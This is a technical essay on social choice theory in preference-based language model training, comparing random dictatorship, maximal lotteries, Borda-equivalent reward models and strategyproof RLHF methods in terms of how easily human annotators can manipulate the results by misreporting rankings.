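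For a deployed model, the greatest concern may be annotators with extreme first choices. If one annotator in a hundred honestly ranks a dangerous answer first, random dictatorship returns it 1% of the time, even if the other 99 rank it last.

Relaxing efficiency helps little. Lederer reports that a strongly SD-strategyproof rule that is nearly efficient must be nearly a random dictatorship. With ten responses, for example, if such a rule gives at most 1% probability to any response that everyone ranks below the same alternative, it must behave like a random dictatorship with probability at least 90%.

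Some strongly SD-strategyproof rules use more than first places. One picks each response with probability proportional to its Borda score, and another with probability proportional to its number of majority wins. With m responses, the majority-wins rule picks a Condorcet winner with probability 2/m, or 20% for ten responses, and no strongly SD-strategyproof rule can guarantee more. The majority-wins rule is also inefficient, because if everyone ranks three responses in the order a, b, c, it picks b a third of the time.

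### Two impossibility theorems

PC-strategyproofness is weaker than strong SD-strategyproofness, so it might leave room for a rule that respects majorities. Brandt and colleagues prove that it doesn't, except in small cases:

- With at least four responses and an odd number of at least five annotators, no Condorcet-consistent rule is PC-strategyproof.
- With at least four responses and at least three annotators, but not four or six, no anonymous, neutral and PC-efficient rule is PC-strategyproof.

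The first proof compares two profiles that differ only in one annotator's report. The following pair is enough for five annotators and four responses.

| Annotator | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | d, b, a, c | b, d, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b |
| 4 | d, c, b, a | d, c, b, a |
| 5 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a, d |

Neither profile has a Condorcet winner. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule is PC-strategyproof, and let p be its lottery for the first profile.

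1. Annotator 3 could report d, a, c, b, which would make d the Condorcet winner. She likes only a better than d, so to keep her honest, p must return a at least as often as b or c: p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a).
2. If annotator 3's true ranking were a, b, d, c, honesty would make b the Condorcet winner. She could obtain p by reporting a, d, c, b. To deter this, p must not return a more often than c or d: p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d).
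3. If annotator 4's true ranking were d, c, a, b, honesty would make a the Condorcet winner. She could obtain p by swapping her last two responses, so p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b).

Together, these conditions give p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b). This is possible only if c has probability 0 and a, b and d have probability 1/3 each.

Three similar comparisons show that the lottery for the second profile must give a, b and c probability 1/3 each. But annotator 2, whose ranking there is b, d, a, c, can swap her top two responses and obtain the lottery for the first profile. This moves the probability of c, her worst response, to d, her second-best, which is a gain under every utility function. The rule is therefore not PC-strategyproof. Adding pairs of annotators with opposite rankings extends the argument to larger odd numbers of annotators. The question is open for even numbers, although the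 theorem holds for homogeneous rules with at least ten annotators.

The maximal lotteries for these two profiles are exactly the ones the proof requires, so they fail only at its last step. Another rule chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every response equal probability. Annotator 2 can't gain under this rule, since it gives each response probability 1/4 in both profiles, but annotator 3 gains under PC by making d certain. As Brandt and colleagues observe, the proof needs only weak PC1-strategyproofness and weak SD-strategyproofness. A Condorcet-consistent rule must violate one of the two. Maximal lotteries satisfy weak PC1-strategyproofness, and the equal-probability rule satisfies weak SD-strategyproofness.

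The second theorem replaces Condorcet-consistency with efficiency and equal treatment. For an even number of annotators, the proof starts with one who ranks a, b, c, one who ranks a, c, b, and the rest split evenly between b, a, c and c, a, b. All of them rank any other responses lower. By symmetry, the rule must be equally likely to choose b and c, and PC-efficiency then requires it to choose a with certainty. If the annotators who rank b first switch to ranking a first, the rule must still choose a with certainty, because otherwise someone who truly held the new ranking could gain by reporting the old one. Now a has the smallest possible majority of first places. Further steps of this kind show that the rule must choose every absolute winner with certainty. A separate argument shows that no PC-efficient rule that does this can be PC-strategyproof.

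Random dictatorship would satisfy all the conditions of the second theorem if SD-efficiency replaced PC-efficiency. Maximal lotteries satisfy all of them except PC-strategyproofness.

### Three responses

Both theorems need at least four responses. With three responses and no majority ties, the rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise gives every response equal probability, is PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof. Under these conditions, it gives the same result as Hoang's variant of maximal lotteries, which ignores the size of each majority. Richard Potthoff proposed the rule in 1970.

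Under PC, an annotator is indifferent between the equal lottery and her middle response. If there is a cycle, she can therefore gain only by making her favourite the Condorcet winner, but she already votes for it against both others. If there is a Condorcet winner, she would prefer a cycle only if the winner is her worst response, and she already votes against it in both comparisons. She also can't replace the winner with one she prefers, because that response loses to the winner despite her vote.

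Under this rule, the annotators who rank b first in profile P no longer gain from the lies that benefited them before. One of them lying alone can only narrow the majority for b over c, and the rule ignores the size of the majority. Brandt and colleagues also extend the rule to profiles with ties.

Under expected utility, the rule gives very little protection against misreporting. Lederer shows that it is strategyproof for annotators who value the middle response at exactly the average of the other two. An annotator who values it more may misreport to break a cycle and make it certain, or, if they value it less, to create a cycle and keep it from being certain.

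Giving every response equal probability when there is no Condorcet winner also becomes unattractive with more responses. If this rule were applied to everything a language model could write, the model would return mostly nonsense.

### When there is always a Condorcet winner

If every profile that can arise has a Condorcet winner, choosing it is strongly SD-strategyproof. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* extends Campbell and Kelly's result for odd numbers of voters to lotteries. If each response is chosen with certainty in some profile, the only strongly SD-strategyproof rules choose the Condorcet winner with a fixed probability and use a random dictatorship with the remaining probability. The same result holds for even numbers of voters if an extra fixed ranking is added to break majority ties.

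This escape is no longer available if the set of possible profiles grows but stays connected, which roughly means that small changes to individual rankings can lead from any profile to any other without leaving the set. Even one additional profile can then leave random dictatorships as the only option.

To see why, suppose that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the rule uses a random dictatorship with probability r and otherwise chooses that winner. In a profile without a Condorcet winner, every response x loses to some response y. If everyone who prefers y to x moves y to the top, y becomes the Condorcet winner, so x can be chosen only through the random dictatorship. But the set of responses above x has not changed in any ranking, so x has the same probability as before. The same holds for every response, so the probabilities in the original profile add up to r. They must also add up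 to 1, so r = 1 and the rule is always a random dictatorship.

A developer might keep reports within a suitable set if responses differed along one scale, such as length, and annotators could only submit rankings that fit that scale. With an odd number of annotators, there would then always be a Condorcet winner. But responses usually differ in accuracy, tone and caution as well, so annotators would often be unable to report their true rankings.

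### Restricting the utility functions

The PC theorems don't directly apply to annotators who follow expected utility, and Gibbard's theorem assumes a rule that protects all of them. Lederer proposes a condition in between, which protects only annotators whose utility functions belong to a chosen set, but it still conflicts with Condorcet-consistency. The conflict remains even if the set contains just one function for each ranking, provided that the values attached to first place, second place and so on are the same for every ranking. This result holds for at least four responses and for five, seven, or at least nine annotators.

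The proof depends on how the second-best and second-worst responses compare with the midpoint between the best and the worst. Suppose the second-best is worth more than the midpoint. Take three annotators with the rankings x, y, …, z; y, z, …, x; and z, x, …, y. Each can make her second-best response certain by swapping her top two, so the honest lottery must be worth at least that much to her. Their combined utility must then be at least three times the value of a second-best response. But x, y and z are each best for one annotator, second-best for another and worst for the third, so the combined value of each is below that total. All other responses are worse than second-best for everyone, so no lottery can reach it.

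If the second-worst response is worth less than the midpoint, the opposite problem arises in a profile with five annotators, where someone whose second-worst response is about to win can get a lottery instead by lying. With four or more responses, the second-best is worth more than the second-worst, so at least one of the two cases always applies. With three, they are the same response, which can be worth exactly the midpoint.

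Lederer shows that strategyproofness is easier to achieve when a rule has to guarantee selection only for responses that many annotators rank first. One of his rules chooses a response for certain if all but k annotators rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for annotators who see a gap in value between their first and second choices at least k times as large as the gap between their second choice and their worst response. With k = 5, an annotator who values the best response at 1 and the worst at 0 meets this condition only if they value their second choice at 1/6 or less.

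Another of his rules always chooses an absolute winner if there is one, and otherwise gives equal probability to every response that somebody ranks first. With three responses, it is strategyproof for annotators who value their second choice at no more than the midpoint between their first and third. With ten responses, if the second to tenth are evenly spaced in value, strategyproofness requires the favourite to exceed the second choice by at least 36 times the gap between neighbouring responses. When there is no absolute winner, the probabilities also don't depend on how many annotators rank each response first. If 50 annotators rank a first, 49 rank b first and one ranks c first, each response has probability 1/3.

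These conditions require each annotator to have a clear favourite. Lederer argues that voters are unlikely to assign similar utilities to very different options. But language models often produce two good answers that differ only in wording, and annotators may be almost indifferent between them. Random dictatorship already guarantees each response a probability equal to its share of first places. Lederer also proves that if annotators are close to indifferent between their top two responses, no ex post efficient rule that is strategyproof for them can guarantee much more.

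### An excuse for maximal lotteries, or a case against majority rule

Brandt and colleagues conclude that two rules stand out. Random dictatorship is PC-strategyproof and satisfies strict participation, while maximal lotteries are PC-efficient and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists, but offer weaker protection against lies. On this view, it would be unfair to reject maximal lotteries for sometimes rewarding lies, since any rule that always chooses Condorcet winners does the same.

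This defence is limited because the theorems prove only that an annotator can gain by lying in some profile. They don't measure how common such lies are or how large the gains are. In the proof with five annotators, every majority has a margin of one, and adding pairs of annotators with opposite rankings keeps the margins at one in any larger population. Another Condorcet-consistent rule could therefore be much harder to exploit in practice. In simulations by Brandl and colleagues, Hoang's variant was vulnerable far less often than ordinary maximal lotteries. The theorems also don't show that Condorcet-consistent rules must allow lies that help the annotator under every utility function, such as those in profile P. The rule with equal probabilities is Condorcet-consistent and prevents such lies, although it can return responses that nobody wants.

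The theorems can also support giving up majority rule. Random dictatorship is a better choice if honest labels matter most, because it provides them without any assumptions about utilities, at least from annotators who act alone. It may also suit prompts with several legitimate answers, such as a request for a poem, when a developer wants each taste represented in proportion to its support.

But random dictatorship has a drawback even if nobody would ever lie. When 60% of annotators agree on the best answer, the model still gives other answers 40% of the time. Maximal lotteries would return the majority's answer every time, and the minority couldn't change that by lying. For medical or safety questions, where a small share of bad answers can do serious harm, this is a strong reason to accept maximal lotteries even though annotators can sometimes manipulate them.

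## Reward modelling as a Borda count, and how easily it is manipulated

Random dictatorship is a useful benchmark, but reward modelling is the method that Nash learning would replace. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count. A developer who trains a model on these rewards is in effect holding a Borda election, so the most important comparison in practice is between maximal lotteries and the Borda count.

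### From pooled comparisons to Borda scores

Let P(x,y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this share from the difference in reward, as σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed labels most likely. With every pair compared equally often, this means maximising

Σ P(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over all ordered pairs of different responses.

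At the maximum, a tiny change in r(x) leaves the sum unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x,y), where both sums run over all y other than x.

The right side is x's Borda count divided by the number of annotators, and the left side is the model's prediction of that quantity. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each response's total wins, though not its wins against any particular rival.

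Adding σ(r(x) − r(x)) = 1/2 to both sides turns the left side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

In profile P, the Borda counts are 6 for b, 5 for a and 4 for c. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for b, 0 for a and −0.27 for c. These rewards imply that 57% of annotators prefer b to a, when only 40% do. The error arises because each option has a single reward for all comparisons. b's reward is high because four of the five annotators prefer it to c, and the same reward is used when b is compared with a.

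Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the equivalence for reward models trained on human feedback. They describe an annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues also pointed out that, since voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, so can annotators whose labels train a reward model.

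The proof assumes that a best fit exists. If everyone prefers x to all other responses, the likelihood keeps rising as r(x) grows, so no finite reward maximises it. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by penalising large rewards, which adds a multiple of r(x) to the left side of the equation. The left side still increases with r(x), so the order stays the same.

They also checked the result on artificial data, using responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's value equalled its number. Above 0.8, it was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value still equalled its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value.

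### When the equivalence fails

The result depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose that, in profile P, the developer never asks anyone to compare b with c. The data then show only that 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer c to a. The model can fit both facts exactly, and it ranks c first, a second and b last. This reverses the Borda order, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

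Halpern and colleagues show that if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from some distribution, the rewards still follow a weighted Borda score, which is the probability that a response beats an opponent drawn from that distribution. Beating a response that appears often counts for more than beating a rare one.

*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists other ways the equivalence can fail. Pipelines may oversample long or controversial responses, and different groups of annotators may label different pairs. The chapter also lists preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, such as intransitive ones, but these don't break the equivalence when annotators compare all pairs equally often, because the derivation doesn't require the model to be correct. For example, the equivalence holds for profile P, whose majorities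 form a cycle.

A real reward model also has to compute all its scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's score may raise or lower others. A true Borda count can never rank x below y when every annotator prefers x, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model may do so if its score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the rewards. The rewards then rank responses by the Copeland rule, which counts the majority contests each response wins. This changes annotators' incentives, because a lie no longer has any effect unless it overturns a majority.

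### Burying a rival

An annotator buries a response when she ranks it below others she likes less. She usually buries the strongest rival of her favourite.

Consider 100 annotators and ten responses. Sixty annotators rank a first and b second, and forty rank b first and a second. All of them rank the other eight responses lower. A first place is worth nine points and a second place eight, so the Borda counts are

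- a: 60 · 9 + 40 · 8 = 860,
- b: 60 · 8 + 40 · 9 = 840.

Response a leads by 20 points. If one of the forty annotators who rank b first moves a from second place to last, a loses eight points and b's score doesn't change. Two such lies reduce the lead to four points, and three put b ahead by 840 to 836, so three annotators out of a hundred can overturn a majority of sixty. The maximal lottery returns a with certainty even if all forty rank it last, because a is an absolute winner.

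The liars label the pair a and b honestly, because they already prefer b. Each false label ranks one of the eight weaker responses above a, which lowers a's score by one point. If all 100 annotators compare all 45 pairs, the data contain 4,500 labels, and 21 false ones are enough to make b win.

The sixty can respond by burying b, but this may leave everyone worse off. Suppose all 100 annotators agree that c is third best. Each annotator who buries a rival moves c up to second place. If twelve of the sixty bury b and all forty bury a, the counts are 540 for a, 744 for b and 752 for c. Response c wins, although every annotator prefers both a and b to it.

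Borda said his method was "intended for only honest men" (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024, *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*).

### Why one annotator has so much influence

The example reflects a general difference between the two rules. With M responses, an annotator who ranks b first and a second gives b one point more than a. If she buries a by ranking it last, she gives b M − 1 points more, so the gap grows by M − 2. She can change any majority margin by at most two, and she can't increase b's margin over a, because she already ranks b above a.

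When 100 annotators split 60 to 40 between the top two responses, the majority's choice leads by 20 points however many weaker responses are on the list. But the number of annotators who must misreport to overturn that lead falls quickly as the list grows.

| Responses | Points each liar moves | Liars needed for b to win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 23 | 21 | 1 |

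If the split stays the same, the lead and the number of liars needed both grow in proportion to the number of annotators. Just over 2.5% of all annotators must lie when there are ten responses, and just over 0.2% when there are a hundred.

These figures depend on everyone agreeing that the other responses are worse. If annotators' rankings were random, the typical gap between two Borda counts would also grow with the number of responses, and a longer list would help a liar much less. Burying is most powerful when there are a few good responses and many poor ones, because a liar can rank each poor response between her favourite and its rival.

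Training data can easily have this form. Halpern and colleagues point out that candidate responses often include many near-copies, which differ only slightly in wording. Adding a near-copy of a poor answer doesn't change a's lead over b in the 60/40 example, but it lets each liar take one more point from a. The developer may therefore make the labels easier to exploit just by sampling more responses.

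### Profiles in which the Borda count is safer

Burying can also fail under the Borda count where it succeeds under a maximal lottery. This happens in the earlier example of a coalition among five annotators, where two rank b > a > c, two rank c > a > b, and one ranks a > b > c.

With honest labels, a has 6 points, b has 5 and c has 4. If the two annotators who rank b first both bury a, ranking it last, a falls to 4 points and c rises to 6. Their last choice, c, then wins instead of their second choice, a. Under the maximal lottery, the same lie makes both of them better off by PC, since it gives b a probability of 3/5.

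Annotators who lie under Borda must therefore be careful where they put the points they take from a rival. With three responses they have no choice, because only c can go between b and a, but with ten they can spread the points over eight weak responses so that none of them catches up.

The Borda count can be strategyproof if voters may report only rankings from a restricted set. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* proves that, among sets meeting a richness condition, the only ones that guarantee this under every tie-breaking rule consist of a single ranking and its cyclic permutations. For three responses, one such set is a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b.

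An annotator can't gain by misreporting within such a set. To report another ranking from it, she has to move one or more of her best responses to the bottom, keeping their order. The responses she moves down all lose the same number of points, and the others all gain the same number. Her lie can therefore change the winner only from a response she moved down to one she likes less.

Profile P contains only these three rankings. Under the maximal lottery, an annotator there who ranks b, c, a can gain, whatever her utilities are, by reporting c, a, b, which is also in this set. So if annotators could submit only cyclic permutations of one ranking, the Borda count would be strategyproof and maximal lotteries would not. Real annotators have no reason to hold only such preferences, and the theorem mainly shows how little it takes to make the Borda count manipulable. But this restricted case is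 a counterexample to the claim that maximal lotteries are always harder to exploit.

### Scores and selection

The Borda scores themselves are not what makes burying profitable. The incentive comes from choosing the response with the highest score.

Suppose a developer picks each response with probability proportional to its Borda count, a rule mentioned earlier as strongly SD-strategyproof. The developer can do this by drawing one annotator and two different responses at random, then returning whichever of the two the annotator says she prefers. A response's chance of being returned is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins across all annotators, which is its Borda count. As under random dictatorship, honesty is best for every utility function, because a label matters only if the developer draws that annotator and that pair, and an honest label then gets her the response she prefers.

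In the 60/40 example, burying a under this rule would reduce its probability by 8/4,500, or about 0.18 percentage points. All of that probability would go to the eight responses that the liar likes less than a, and none to b. When only the top score counts, by contrast, she can give points to weak responses without harming herself, as long as none of them wins.

The drawback of this protection is that the proportional rule usually returns a response that every annotator ranks below both a and b. With honest labels, it returns a 19.1% of the time, b 18.7% of the time, and one of these lower-ranked responses the remaining 62.2% of the time. Even a response that everyone ranks first has a probability of only 2/M, which is 20% with ten responses and 2% with a hundred.

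Training on a reward model falls between these rules, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model determines where. If the penalty has strength τ, the ideal trained model gives response x a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r(x)/τ). The following table applies this formula to profile P, assuming the reference model gives each response probability 1/3.

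| Selection | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to Borda count | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Reward model, τ = 1 | 32.5% | 42.7% | 24.8% |
| Reward model, τ = 0.05 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Highest Borda count | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a strong penalty and opinions close to evenly split on each pair, the probabilities depend almost linearly on the Borda counts. Annotators then gain little or nothing by burying, for the same reason as under the proportional rule, but training also barely changes the model. With a weak penalty, the option with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability, and the incentive to bury returns. A developer who uses a reward model therefore has to choose between giving annotators a large effect on the model and giving them a reason to be honest.

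*Aggregation* obscures this choice. The chapter says that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, raises the probability of responses in proportion to their Borda scores. The proofs establish only that responses with higher scores get larger increases. If the increases were exactly proportional to the scores, and the reference model gave all responses equal probability, DPO would be strategyproof for single annotators. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats DPO as equivalent, in its setting, to training on a reward model, and shows that both choose the Borda winner when nothing keeps the model near its starting point.

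### How often a single annotator can gain

Examples prove that the Borda count can reward lies, but they don't show how often it does. Researchers have studied that frequency mostly for elections, using several definitions of success.

Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, worked out when a voter can gain by misreporting their ranking in elections with three candidates and strict rankings. They concluded that the Borda count is significantly more vulnerable to this than the Copeland rule, though both became less vulnerable as the number of voters grew. In its survey of earlier work, *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) reports that, more generally, both theory and simulations show that one voter can rarely manipulate a large election.

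Holliday and colleagues tested how hard it is to find a lie that benefits the voter without knowing everyone's vote. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast a single vote under eight voting rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's utilities and limited information about the election, such as which candidate wins each head-to-head contest. The researchers measured success by the average gain in expected utility, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

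The Borda count was highly manipulable even when the networks knew only who would win each contest, not by how much. Smaller networks could learn to exploit it than could learn to exploit Stable Voting, a recent rule that respects majorities. Split Cycle and Minimax were the most resistant rules overall. Both always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one; otherwise, Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. When the experimenters placed voters and candidates at random on a plane and had voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating either rule.

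These results suggest that an annotator wouldn't need detailed knowledge of other people's labels to exploit a reward model. But they concern small groups, where one vote often matters, and Holliday and colleagues did not include maximal lotteries.

The existing counts for maximal lotteries also don't allow a like-for-like comparison. Brandl and colleagues found that under maximal lotteries, somebody can gain in nearly every profile without a Condorcet winner, even when there are many annotators. Under the Borda count, the share of vulnerable profiles falls towards zero as the population grows, so by this measure maximal lotteries look much worse in large populations.

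But counting vulnerable profiles ignores the size of the gain. In a majority cycle, almost every label changes a maximal lottery slightly, while a single lie usually leaves the Borda winner unchanged but occasionally replaces it. If rankings are random, majority margins are typically of the order of √n for n annotators. An annotator's gain in a cycle then shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and so does the chance that her lie changes the Borda winner. Her average gain should therefore fall at about the same rate under both rules, even though the counts of vulnerable profiles behave very differently.

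### How often a coalition can gain

Coalitions are a greater threat to the Borda count. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* analyses large elections in which every ranking is equally likely. With three candidates, a coalition of at least 2√n voters (200 out of 10,000) can very likely manipulate the Borda count. Against coalitions of fewer than 0.25√n voters (25 out of 10,000), the Borda count is less vulnerable than plurality voting, which counts only first places.

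*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proves that finding the right lies is NP-hard for two manipulators, so no known method solves every case quickly. Yet the paper's own methods found optimal lies in almost all the random elections tested. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) likewise concludes that the rule offers little defence against coalitions.

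People's preferences are usually more alike than random rankings. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) models this by giving each voter one shared ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise. A profile is manipulable if a group of voters of any size could lie about their rankings and get a winner they all prefer. Each rule has a critical value of θ below which large elections are almost always manipulable and above which they almost never are.

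For the Borda count with M candidates, the critical value is (M − 2)/(M + 1). We can recover it by calculating how far burying moves the gap between a and b, the top two candidates in the shared ranking:

- Voters with the shared ranking give a one point more than b. The random voters cancel out on average, so a leads by θ points per voter.
- Half of the random voters prefer b to a, and they make up (1 − θ)/2 of the population. When honest, they give b (M + 1)/3 points more than a on average.
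- By ranking b first and a last, they raise this difference to M − 1. The gap moves by (1 − θ)(M − 2)/3 points per voter in total.

The lies succeed if this movement exceeds a's lead of θ, which happens exactly when θ is below (M − 2)/(M + 1). This threshold approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, so a coalition can succeed even when nearly everyone shares the same ranking. For maximin (also called Minimax), the threshold stays at 1/7 with three or more candidates.

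Durand compared the model's predictions with Netflix ratings and with data from FairVote, an organisation that studies elections. The model ranked most rules correctly by how often coalitions could manipulate them, although it was less accurate for a few. *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, which combines simulations with real elections, also finds the Borda count particularly manipulable.

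Durand's study doesn't cover maximal lotteries, but the guarantee for absolute winners gives a bound on θ. The response ranked first in the shared ranking receives, on average, a share θ + (1 − θ)/M of first places. This share exceeds one half when θ > (M − 2)/(2M − 2). In a large population, the response is then almost certainly an absolute winner, in which case no coalition can gain under a maximal lottery.

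| Responses | Critical θ, Borda count | Critical θ, maximin | Upper bound for maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 14% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 73% | 14% | 44% |
| 50 | 94% | 14% | 49% |

When 60% of annotators share a ranking of ten responses and the rest rank them at random, some coalition can almost always manipulate the Borda count, but almost none can manipulate the maximal lottery. With three responses, the bound shows no advantage for maximal lotteries.

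The true critical value for maximal lotteries may be lower. Durand proves that the critical value is at most 25% for every rule that returns a single winner and always chooses a Condorcet winner. But the proof relies on all the liars preferring the same new winner, and under a maximal lottery they may each be hoping for a different response.

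## The case for building truthfulness into the learning method

Annotators can sometimes gain by lying under both maximal lotteries and the Borda count, and random dictatorship avoids this by giving up compromise. Some researchers conclude that choosing among existing voting rules isn't enough, and want developers to design the learning method so that honest labels are each annotator's best choice, or very nearly so. This approach comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth.

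### Annotators with rewards instead of rankings

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each response by d numerical features, which the developer knows. An annotator has a weight for each feature, and a response's reward to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. Each of k annotators labels n pairs of responses that the developer fixed in advance.

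An honest annotator labels according to the Bradley–Terry model, so she usually but not always picks the response with the higher reward. She lies by labelling as if she had different weights. A method is strategyproof if honest labels give her at least as much expected reward as labels based on any other weights, whatever the other annotators do. It is ε-strategyproof if no lie can raise her expected reward by more than ε.

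In this model, annotators can exaggerate their preferences. An annotator who values one response 0.1 more than another would honestly choose it about 52% of the time. If she chooses it every time, the developer infers a much stronger preference. This matters because the developer aims to maximise welfare, the average of all annotators' expected rewards, which gives more weight to stronger preferences.

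### What one liar can do

Suppose one annotator cares only about a response's first feature and another cares only about its second. Response a scores 1/2 on both features, and b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so a method that maximises welfare returns a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as she likes the first, a's apparent total falls to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so the method returns b. Her actual reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

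They also construct a case in which one liar destroys almost all the welfare. With eleven annotators, it looks like this:

- Ten annotators give weight 1/10 to the first feature and care about nothing else. The eleventh gives weight 1 to the second feature.
- Response a scores almost 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others.
- Response b scores a tiny amount ε on the second feature and almost 1 on a third, which nobody cares about.

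With honest labels, a has a total reward of almost 1 and b has ε. The eleventh annotator instead labels as if she cared only about the third feature, with weight 1. If b's score on that feature is slightly higher than a's score on the first, b appears to have the higher total. The method then returns b, so she gains ε and the other ten lose all their reward.

The construction requires the honest majority to care very little. The model allows weights of up to 1, but the ten honest annotators each have weight 1/10, so their combined weight only equals that of one annotator who exaggerates as much as she can. The lie would fail if each of the ten had weight 1.

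### The price of exact truthfulness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an exactly strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. If each annotator's favourite outcome is worth 1 to her, average welfare can fall short of the best by (k − 1)/k.

For methods that return a single response, the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a strategyproof rule that can return at least three responses must always return the favourite of one particular annotator, called the dictator. If that favourite is worthless to everyone else, and the others all love a response that the dictator likes almost as much, the rule achieves about 1/k of the best welfare, where k is the number of annotators.

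When annotators have different favourites but the same second choice, b, random dictatorship never returns b. Suppose b is worth almost 1 to everyone, while each favourite is worth 1 to one annotator and almost nothing to the rest. With k annotators, random dictatorship then achieves about 1/k of the best welfare, or 1% with 100 annotators. It can't do worse than 1/k if all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each annotator's favourite is worth 1 to her, because she has at least a 1/k chance of getting it.

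The proof is less secure for other randomised methods, because it assumes that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only return one of two fixed responses. Without the efficiency condition, Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules based on one annotator's ranking. For example, a rule could draw an annotator and return one of her two best responses with equal probability. She would have no reason to lie, and in the example above the rule would return b half the time.

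Moving b further down each annotator's ranking repairs this part of the argument. Let each annotator have p − 1 responses that only she likes, all worth almost 1 to her, with the shared response b just below them. If a rule draws one annotator and treats all responses alike, it can't return her p-th choice more often than an earlier one without rewarding lies, so it returns b with probability at most 1/p. As p grows, welfare again approaches 1/k of the best possible. An averaging argument covers rules that favour particular responses, and rules limited to two responses can't help much if there are enough responses overall.

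A second gap in the published proof is harder to close. The proof assigns one set of rewards to each ranking, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for every utility function that fits the ranking. A randomised method that responds to the strength of preferences might meet the proof's weaker condition without being a mixture of the kind Gibbard describes, so the proof doesn't establish the bound for such methods.

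The worst case may also be far from typical. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about something and most people mildly want the opposite. When they tested random dictatorship on human choices about language model responses, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, the loss was limited because this extreme pattern did not occur.

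### Taking the median of each feature's weights

To avoid the drawbacks of exact truthfulness, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept approximate truthfulness and restrict the problem. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable.

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from her own labels.
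2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that contains the weights behind her labels with high probability.
3. Choose one set of weights from each confidence set and take the median for every feature. Do this for all possible choices.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give a feature the weights −3, −1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The average is −0.1 and the median is 0.5. If the annotator with weight −3 reports −30, the average falls to −5.5, but the median stays at 0.5. She could move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which would move it further from her own weight.

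Using the median of annotators' weights for each feature protects against lies if the developer can set each feature's level independently. The method then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. An annotator who likes a feature already gets what she wants when the median is positive. When it is negative, her weight is already above the median, and raising it further changes nothing. The method would therefore be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew everyone's reported weights without error.

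In practice, the developer estimates weights from noisy labels. If an annotator likes a feature only slightly, her confidence set may include negative weights, and the cautious fourth step may use one of them. She can prevent this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any lie is at most of the order of

κ · √(d/n),

where κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the developer could choose. Four times as many labels per annotator halve the bound. With 100 features and 400 labels from each annotator, √(d/n) is still 1/2, so the guarantee requires either few features or a great many labels.

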